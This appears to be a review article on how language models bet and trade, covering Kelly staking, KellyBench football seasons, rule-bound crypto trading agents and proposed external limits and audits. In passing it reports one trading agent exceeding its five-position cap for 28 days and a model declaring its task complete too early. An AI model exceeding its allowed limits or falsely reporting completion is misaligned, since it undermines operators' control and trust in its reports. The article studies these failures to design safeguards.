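Staking the maximum gives the highest average score but can quickly ruin a player. On a six-to-four split, a 95% stake multiplies the balance by 1.95 after a win and by 0.05 after a loss. Three wins and two losses, the most likely result of five rounds, leave less than 2% of the money. The Kelly criterion sets the stake at 20% for that split and 80% for nine to one. Li and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had none, also staked more than 60% at every set of odds. Still, the results show that a reasoning model can be very good at picking the more likely outcome but bad at limiting its risk.

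### Writing out the reasoning

Written reasoning can help because each step becomes part of the text the model reads when it produces the next one. A model that has written "0.3 × $3 = $0.90" can compare $0.90 with the $1 stake. Without written steps, it has to get from the odds to a decision in a single computation.

Careful reasoning can lead to a larger bet on tails if the first step is "tails is due". Reasoning can also fail at the last step. In Foster's experiments, models calculated the correct mix of two actions and then argued for one of them.

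*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) separated the effects of reasoning from those of stating the costs. The models made a prediction, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either acted on it or passed the decision to a person. The prompt stated how accurate a simple forecasting rule had been in similar cases. A wrong action cost four times as much as asking a person. If *p* is the chance that the prediction is right, acting is better when 4(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or when *p* is above 75%. The calculation is the same as for a bet with known odds.

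The table shows how often two models made the better choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

A model can't work out the 75% cut-off without the costs, so the first and third rows partly measure lucky guesses. It is fairer to compare the second and fourth rows, where the model is given the costs. There, reasoning added about 15 percentage points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Even with reasoning, Qwen, a small model, made the wrong choice about a fifth of the time.

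The prompt also provided the accuracy figure, so the experiment mainly tests whether a model can use a probability it has been given. Reasoning may help a gambler less if they start with the wrong probability.

### The same decision as an intervention, an insurance policy and a bet

Training on examples can teach a model to follow a calculation through to a decision. It can also teach a bias if the examples contain one. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data between models, a model's loss aversion depended on which data it was trained on.

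Yamin and colleagues trained models to make the same choice however the prompt describes it. They used 20 public datasets on subjects such as loans, machine failures and students dropping out. Each decision appeared in eight wordings, three of which are close to the subject of insurance and gambling:

| Wording | Offer |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Spend 100 to avoid a loss of 1,100 if the event happens |
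| Insurance | Pay a premium of 100 for cover against a loss of 1,100 |
| Bet | Stake 100 to win 1,000 if the event happens |

All three are worth accepting when the chance of the event is above 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. If a student has a 20% chance of dropping out, accepting each one is better than refusing it by an average of 120. For the bet, this is 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 100. For the other two, it is 0.2 × 1,100 − 100.

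The researchers first asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning any stakes, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence with one of the offers and asked for a probability and a decision. This method can reveal two errors. A model might change its probability when only the stakes have changed, or make a decision that contradicts the probability it has just stated.

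Six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families made both errors. When they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities. Asking for reasoning cut this to between 5 and 8% in three of the models, but the other three still contradicted themselves at least 15% of the time. Mentioning the stakes also shifted the models' probabilities by roughly 10 to 27 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between answers. An apparent preference for insurance could therefore come partly from a change in the model's beliefs when insurance is offered.

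Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on example answers, without RL. Each example gave the model's own original probability and the decision that followed from it. Some models learned to give only the probability and the decision, while others also learned to write out the calculation.

### How far the training carries over

Training on short answers reduced contradictory decisions in every model and cut the shift in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points. The improvement in decisions carried over to subjects left out of training, where five of the six models had error rates within 3 percentage points of their rates on familiar subjects.

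The training carried over less well to new kinds of offer. When the researchers left out both betting and trading, for instance, or both insurance and intervention, models trained on short answers still made contradictory decisions in 16 to 43% of cases of the omitted kinds. Models trained to write out the calculation did best on familiar wordings, where the three strongest erred less than 2% of the time. But on entirely new kinds of offer, three of the six did worse than they had before training, when they were simply asked to reason. They seem to have learned to handle particular wordings better than they learned the general rule.

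DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used similar training to teach Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking a person. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including in a film-rating task that was not in its training. That task covered a new subject but involved a familiar kind of choice, and Yamin and colleagues' models also did well on tasks of this sort.

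When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85%, and used it in otherwise correct arithmetic. If the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for asking, the model chose correctly only 48 to 68% of the time.

Yamin and colleagues trained their models to notice missing information. They replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as how many days a contract takes to settle. Before training, models that answered directly were right about what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11 to 43% of problems. Training raised this to between 85 and 99.7%. The trained models were less good at making the decision when nothing was missing, so the researchers passed those problems to a second model trained only on complete decisions. In five of the six cases, this combination was the most accurate system, at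 88 to 99% overall. A similar check could stop an agent from betting on a machine with unknown odds as if it knew them.

### Consistent decisions from a false belief

Training a model to act on its beliefs doesn't make the beliefs true. Yamin and colleagues deliberately used each model's own probabilities as the target, whether or not they were accurate. If a model assigns a 70% chance to a fair coin landing tails after three heads, the same method would train it to bet on tails whenever the payout made the bet worthwhile at that probability.

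Training a model to act on its beliefs could make the gambler's fallacy more expensive. The earlier bet returns $2.00 on heads and $1.90 on tails. A model that wrongly believes tails is more likely, but ignores that belief and chooses heads, breaks even on average. Once trained to act on the belief, it chooses tails and loses an average of 5 cents per dollar bet.

The training is better suited to correcting bets on overpriced insurance, where the player may know the odds and still make a losing bet. In principle, a model that consistently followed expected value would refuse both even money and insurance on a blackjack at the usual odds. It would also refuse to insure a house at any price above the expected loss, which is too strict for an owner who can't afford to lose the house.

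Neither study tests loss chasing, because both present each decision separately. A model could make every separate choice correctly and still raise its stakes after losses in a long game. To train a model not to chase losses, the examples would need to include a changing balance and a history of wins and losses, with the correct stake unaffected by the last result.

### Warnings in the prompt

A warning in the prompt is the simplest remedy, but its effect depends on the bias. *CogBias* tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all now old, with instructions such as to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. Without these instructions, the models chose the first option in opinion questions 78% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. The instructions raised a score for ignoring the order of options by 40.5 percentage points, but raised accuracy on questions about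 social stereotypes by only 5.9 points.

The instructions lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on judgement questions, which cover errors such as anchoring and sunk-cost reasoning. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the one the same model gave when the question left out the misleading detail. The instructions made almost no difference to the set of biases that includes the gambler's fallacy, but none of the questions in that set tests the fallacy itself.

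The results may be uneven partly because some warnings specify what a model should do, while others specify only what it should avoid. "Ignore the order of the options" is a complete instruction. "Don't be misled by streaks" doesn't give the probability, so a model that had predicted a reversal could comply by predicting that the streak will continue. A warning that states the probability, such as "The chance of heads is 50% whatever came before", is harder to misapply.

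Even specific instructions have uneven effects. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, telling models that the slot machine was a losing game nearly eliminated Gemini's bankruptcies but not LLaMA's. Asking models to think like a rational investor barely changed Bini and colleagues' results.

*CogBias* also tried to reduce biases without relying on the prompt, by removing a direction from the activations of Llama and Qwen, much as Lee and colleagues did for bet size. The direction was the average difference between prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it. This cut the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. When used against judgement biases, it also lowered Qwen's scores on 25 other tests by an average of 19 percentage points. Doing the same with a random direction reduced the biases almost as much, with the learned directions only 1.6% better. Most of the improvement therefore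 seems to come from disturbing the activations in general rather than from removing a particular bias.

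## What follows for agents that manage money

Neither training nor warnings reliably remove gambling errors, so anyone who gives an agent money also needs limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement. Setting those limits requires some idea of how much a sensible bettor would stake.

### The Kelly rule as a yardstick

For a repeated bet with known odds, the Kelly criterion gives the exact fraction of the balance to stake, *f* = (*rp* − *q*) / *r*, where *p* is the chance of winning, *q* = 1 − *p* and *r* is the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins. The numerator is the expected profit per dollar staked. Under this rule, an agent should not bet on Lee and colleagues' slot machine (*r* = 2), but should stake a tenth of its balance if the machine wins 40% of the time.

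The rule works by maximising the average growth of the logarithm of the balance:

*p* ln(1 + *rf*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*).

A win multiplies the balance by 1 + *rf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The table shows what $100 becomes on the 40% machine after 100 rounds with exactly 40 wins.

| Share of the balance staked each round | Final balance |
|---|---|
| 5% | $209 |
| 10% (Kelly) | $264 |
| 20% | $107 |
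| 30% | $7 |

All four stakes have a positive expected value, but staking three times the Kelly amount loses nearly everything. The order of the wins doesn't affect these totals, because multiplying the same numbers in any order gives the same result.

On this machine, a Kelly bettor's stake rises from $10 to $12 after a win and falls from $10 to $9 after a loss, which is the reverse of loss chasing.

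When the odds are uncertain, a loss is a further reason to bet less. A player who has seen 40 wins in 100 rounds and then loses once should lower the estimated win rate to 39.6%, which cuts the Kelly fraction from 10% to 9.4%.

How well the rule works depends on the accuracy of the probability put into it. A player who thinks the 40% machine wins half the time will stake 25% and turn $100 into $35 over the same 100 rounds. A player with the same mistaken belief who stakes half that amount would end with $249. This is why professionals often stake only part of what the rule gives. Grady and colleagues give the example of Bill Benter, who did this when betting on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model.

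### A season of football bets

KellyBench, by Grady and colleagues at the London start-up General Reasoning, is the most detailed test so far of how language models bet with realistic odds. Each run started with £220 and lasted about 120 matchdays. The models wrote their own forecasting programs and could retrain them as new results came in. All five models tested are from spring 2026 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

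| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs (of 5) | Forecast gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

News reports such as Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) mention eight models because the first version of the study included three more. Grady and colleagues later left those three out of the main results because they couldn't reliably finish the season. Arcee Trinity placed no bets in two of its three runs. Grok 4.20 got stuck in loops and declared the task complete too early in two of its runs, and went bankrupt in the third. Its looping and early stopping have more to do with operating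 the software than with gambling.

### Bad forecasts or bad stakes?

Grady and colleagues conclude that the models lost mainly because their forecasts were worse than the bookmakers'. The last column of the table measures this. It shows the model's log loss minus the market's on the bets it placed. Log loss is the logarithmic score that Binz and colleagues used, averaged over the bets, so a lower value is better. Under fair odds, a bettor who spreads the whole balance over the possible results in proportion to their estimated probabilities has an average growth rate of

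market's log loss − bettor's log loss.

Such a bettor makes money only by forecasting better than the market. A gap of 0.016 would shrink the balance by about 1.6% per match, before the bookmaker's margin. The models with larger gaps lost more money, although five models are too few to establish a pattern.

Claude Opus 4.6's first bet in one run shows how a sound staking rule, correctly applied, can still produce a bad bet if the forecast is wrong. Burnley, newly promoted, were playing the champions, Manchester City. The bookmaker's odds implied at most a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win, but Opus's program put it at 40.1%. A win would return a profit of £7 per pound staked, so the full Kelly stake was 32% of the balance. Opus staked a quarter of that, about £17, and lost. After more losses, it rebuilt its program to give more weight to the bookmaker's odds, and its balance recovered from £135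 to £219.

Poor stake sizing made the losses worse. In 7 of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it when betting, and in 9 it used neither the Kelly rule nor any other principled method to size its bets. In one run, Kimi K2.5 staked 98% of its money on a single match because of a garbled command. A Gemini run placed thirteen bets on one matchday, totalling 38% of its balance.

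A bettor with no advantage over the odds should have staked as little as possible. Betting a penny on each of the 120 matchdays would have satisfied the rules and lost at most £1.20 of the £220, or about 0.5%, which would have beaten every model's average. One GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets for most of the season after its program failed to outperform the market.

The season was a hard test for people too. A person with two years of experience in football modelling made 5.1% in a single run, with only 39 bets. The strategy had a 38% chance of losing money, calculated from that person's own probabilities. An AI researcher new to sports betting lost 4.3%. When Grady and colleagues gave Opus the checklist that experts used to grade strategies, it lost an average of 0.7% over three runs, compared with 11.2% in the main test. This suggests that Opus could follow better methods than it chose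 for itself, though three runs is a small sample.

### Was a gambling fallacy to blame?

The published results give no clear sign of a gambling fallacy, though some runs contain suspicious bets. In one run, GLM-5 rose to £464 by winning bets on unlikely results, then fell to £155 while backing underdogs in the last fifteen matchdays. Loss chasing doesn't explain this decline well, because it followed large gains. In another run, Kimi K2.5 ignored its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its final bet. Loss chasing fits that bet better, but the account of the run doesn't give a motive.

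Other runs suggest the opposite. In one, Opus lowered its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses, as a careful bettor should when losses give reason to doubt the forecasts.

In 22 of the 25 runs, the models misjudged the chances of draws or unlikely results. These are mistaken beliefs about football teams, not about streaks. One of Kimi's programs, for example, overrated Sheffield United because it averaged thirty years of results, a method that doesn't assume a win is due. Grady and colleagues didn't compare stakes after wins with stakes after losses, so their main results can't rule out a modest tendency to chase losses.

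### Trading agents with rules around them

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, October 2026) did look at behaviour after losses. It analysed 2,627 completed trades by four AI agents between February and August. The researchers work for Hygentra AI, which built the agents and is preparing to sell access to similar agents, so the company had an interest in the result. Most trades were in cryptocurrencies. Hygentra simulated 82% of all the trades against live prices and placed the rest as real orders.

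Each trade had a stop, a price at which software would close the position to limit the loss. Of the agents' total losses, 97.5% fell within these stops. If a position with a 1% stop loses 1.2%, this measure counts 1 percentage point as inside the limit and 0.2 as outside, so it can stay high even when many trades overshoot slightly. Depending on the agent, between 1.7% and 12.5% of losing trades went past the stop by more than 0.05 percentage points.

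The agents also did not set wider stops after losing. For three of them, the median stop was the same after a win, after one loss and after two losses in a row. The fourth used a slightly tighter stop after losses, 1.0% instead of 1.25%.

However, the amount at risk depends on the position size as well as the distance to the stop. A $1,000 position with a 1% stop puts $10 at risk, and a $2,000 position with the same stop puts $20 at risk. The records lack the position size for about 89% of trades, so an agent could have doubled its positions after every loss and still passed. Naja and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the model chose the size. Their description of the system leaves size out of the model's decisions, but their conclusion includes it.

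They also report that the agents didn't trade more often after losses. The share of trades opened after a loss matched each agent's overall loss rate to within 0.3 percentage points. But these two figures must match almost exactly for any agent that holds one position at a time, because each loss is followed by one next trade. An agent that waited a day after each win and a minute after each loss would still pass this test. These agents could hold several positions at once, so the test might detect one that opened a burst of trades after a loss. Measuring the time from each result to the next trade would be far more informative.

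### What the rules contributed

People at Hygentra designed each strategy and its risk rules. The model chose what to trade, in which direction, and where to put the stop and the profit target. Separate software then opened and closed the positions, so the model could not hold a losing position past its stop to wait for a recovery. The 97.5% figure is therefore mostly evidence about the software, and only weak evidence of how the same model would behave without it.

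The limits also failed twice. Each agent was allowed at most five positions at a time, but one reached seven and stayed above five for 28 days. Software that rejected any position beyond the fifth would have prevented this. That agent went on to make the highest average profit of the four, so its returns would not have revealed the problem. In August, a configuration change switched off the stops and profit targets for 13 days, during a sharp rise in prices.

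Keeping to the rules didn't guarantee a profit. One agent lost an average of 0.043% per trade, and would still have lost 0.023% if no trade had fallen past its stop-loss. As in the football season, limits could reduce losses but couldn't create an advantage.

Hygentra did not run a comparison with the rules removed, which would show how much they contributed. It could do so by giving copies of the same agent identical simulated prices, enforcing the stops for half the copies, and letting the others decide whether to close each losing position.

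### The same instructions, different models

Rong and colleagues' poker results show why operators need to repeat their checks when they replace an agent's model. As the compulsory bets grew from 1% to 20% of the starting chips, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut back most. The share of hands it entered fell by nearly 5 percentage points per step over the three increases. GPT-5.4 mainly reduced its raises and kept entering many hands. If an operator swapped one of these models for the other, the agent could respond differently to rising costs even if nothing else about it changed.

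GPT-5.4 won a large share of hands, but its average winning hand in mixed games brought in 130 chips, compared with 168 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting wins also leaves out the chips lost in other hands, so GPT-5.4's share of hands won isn't evidence that it managed its chips best.

Instructions can also change how an agent responds to poor results. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of trading in five US shares with 32 agents per model. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch between trading on price patterns and trading on company accounts. The researchers gave half of the agents a personality prompt describing loss aversion, and varied three other traits in the same way, including a tendency to follow the majority. The four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-72B, are all old or small.

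Only the loss-aversion prompt had the expected effect in all four. A random agent with the prompt scored higher than a random agent without it on sticking with its style after a worse period 76 to 84% of the time. Two of the twelve tests on the other three traits were statistically significant, both narrowly.

This is evidence of how the models follow a personality prompt, and doesn't show that they were loss-averse without one. The score also counts a fall in profit from 5% to 2% as a worse period, although the agent is still making money. Staying with a disappointing style isn't loss chasing unless the agent also takes more risk. But the result is a reason to keep emotional attitudes to losses out of a trading agent's instructions.

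### How little a few weeks of returns can show

In Alpha Arena, a public contest, the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade contracts linked to cryptocurrency prices without human intervention. According to Naja and colleagues, the models differed in how much risk they took and how long they held positions, and some contradicted their own plans. Nof1 cautioned that the first season was short and that its results were statistically weak and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

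A calculation shows how weak such evidence can be. Bitcoin's annualized volatility during the Hygentra study was 47.5%, which means a typical swing of about 13% over four weeks. If six traders with no skill took independent positions as volatile as Bitcoin, on average the best would be up by about 17% after four weeks and the worst down by the same amount. Their ranking would look decisive even though the differences were due only to chance.

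A skilled trader would be hard to spot. Someone with a true advantage of 20% a year over an unskilled rival, and the same volatility as that rival, would beat them over four weeks only about 53% of the time. The expected gain would take more than twenty years to reach two standard errors. Real contestants often hold similar positions, which would narrow the gaps between their results but make those results depend even more on the market.

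The football test had the same problem on a smaller scale. With three runs per model, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11% and GPT-5.4 lost 13.6%, according to the website AI Directory. With five runs, the order reversed. Grady and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two. They estimated that about a third of seasons simulated from Opus's results would end in profit.

Even six months of trades can leave the right stake very uncertain. Hygentra's most profitable agent won 55.1% of its 178 trades, and its average win was 1.17 times its average loss. If every win and loss were of average size, the Kelly rule would put 17% of the balance at risk on each trade. But the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 47.7% to 62.2%, which gives Kelly stakes from 3% to 30% of the balance. The true uncertainty is larger, because many of the trades overlapped and so weren't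 independent.

Over a short period, the size of an agent's bets is more informative than its profits. An agent that bets 98% of its balance even once needs a limit, whether or not the bet wins.

### Limits outside the model

The most direct safeguard is a maximum stake that the betting or trading software enforces, because a model may not follow a limit stated only in the prompt. A limit of 5% of the balance would have blocked Kimi's accidental bet, whatever its cause, and most of the large opening bets that bankrupted Gemini on Lee and colleagues' slot machine.

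A limit slows growth when the agent really does have an advantage. On the 40% slot machine, a 5% limit would leave the player with $209 instead of $264 after the 100 rounds. That $55 difference is small compared with what an agent can lose by trusting an overconfident forecast.

A maximum stake doesn't stop an agent from making bad bets indefinitely. An agent that staked 5% of its balance every round on the original 30% machine would still lose an average of about 39% of its money over 100 rounds. Lee and colleagues' LLaMA agents went bankrupt mainly by continuing to bet and choosing their stakes again, so the software should also limit the total loss.

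That limit would stop a sound strategy more often than one might expect. Suppose a player stakes the Kelly fraction on the 40% machine indefinitely, and the software ends the game if the balance falls 20% below its starting point. Even though the player has a real advantage, the game will end this way about three times in four, or a little under half the time if the player stakes half the Kelly fraction. A loss limit that pauses the agent until a person has looked at the forecasts would keep some of the protection without always abandoning the strategy, but it takes up someone's time.

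Operators also need to test the limits. The software could refuse new positions whenever the stops are off. This would have reduced the exposure during Hygentra's August outage, but it would also mean missing trades during a fault. Naja and colleagues describe both failures but didn't test a fix for either.

### No targets chosen by the agent

An agent shouldn't choose its own profit target, because self-set goals doubled the average bankruptcy rate of four models in one of Lee and colleagues' games. The owner can instead set a time limit, a loss limit and a rule for when no bet is worth making. The agent must be allowed to do nothing, because one that has to bet regularly, as in KellyBench, might search for reasons to trade.

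An owner who has a real target may reasonably accept a gamble to reach it. The owner should then set the target, and the software should prevent the agent from raising it. Lee and colleagues' evidence comes from small or older models playing a game, so it remains unproven that this would help current trading agents.

### Let code calculate and place the stake

Models can write a correct staking formula and then not use it, as seven of the football runs showed. It is safer to have the model supply only a probability and let fixed code calculate the stake, apply the limits and place the bet. The model then cannot replace the calculated stake with a round number or a bet meant to recover a loss. Foster's experiments support the general idea, since models chose options with the right probabilities almost perfectly when they used a random-number tool but often failed when they had to decide whether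 to use it.

The model's probability estimate is the remaining weakness. Code can reduce the damage by combining that estimate with the market's. For Burnley, averaging the model's 40.1% with the bookmaker's 12.5% gives 26.3%, which cuts the stake from about 8% of the balance to 4%. That is still too high if the market is right. Giving the model less weight would lower the stake further, but would also discard more of any useful information in its estimate.

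The simple Kelly formula also considers one bet at a time. Thirteen stakes can each look reasonable and still add up to far too much, especially if the same mistaken assumption lies behind all of them, so the code also needs to limit the total. With fixed code, the model can't reduce a stake for a reason the formula leaves out. One solution is to let the model lower the calculated stake but never raise it. Grady and colleagues didn't test a version of their benchmark in which code set the stakes.

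### Audit the stakes after wins and losses

An audit can reveal loss chasing before it causes a large loss if the records contain every stake, the balance at the time, the odds and the model's probability. Auditors should divide each stake by the stake that the agreed rule would have set, then compare the averages after wins and after losses. This is more reliable than comparing dollar amounts, because a Kelly bettor's stakes rise after wins. The bet-to-balance ratio adjusts for the balance, but it can still change for a good reason, such as more favourable odds.

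The comparison can also expose faults unrelated to fallacies. In Gemini's most profitable football run, the code calculated every stake from a fixed £200 instead of the current balance. This error makes the ratio of stake to balance rise whenever the balance falls, as it does for a loss chaser. An auditor couldn't tell the two apart from the ratio alone, but would want to correct either.

Detecting a small effect takes many bets. GPT-5.4 placed an average of 115 bets per season. Suppose half followed a win and half a loss, and the share of bankroll staked normally varied by about 5 percentage points from one bet to the next. The difference between the average stakes after wins and after losses would then have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so an agent that staked 10% after wins and 11% after losses could easily go undetected.

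Replaying decisions would avoid much of this wait. The operator copies the agent's prompt just before a bet, changes the last result from a loss to a win, and keeps everything else the same, including the balance and the odds. Repeating this many times shows how much the reported result alone affects the stake. For independent bets with known odds, it should have no effect. Where the odds are uncertain, a loss may justify a lower stake but not a higher one. If the agent keeps notes on earlier trades, the operator should run the replay with and without them, because a lesson drawn from bad luck can affect later choices.

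Replays use only computing time and put no money at risk. They require the operator to edit the history consistently, since an agent may react to a mismatch between its balance and the reported result. Neither Grady and colleagues nor Naja and colleagues ran replays, though both had long records of their agents' decisions.
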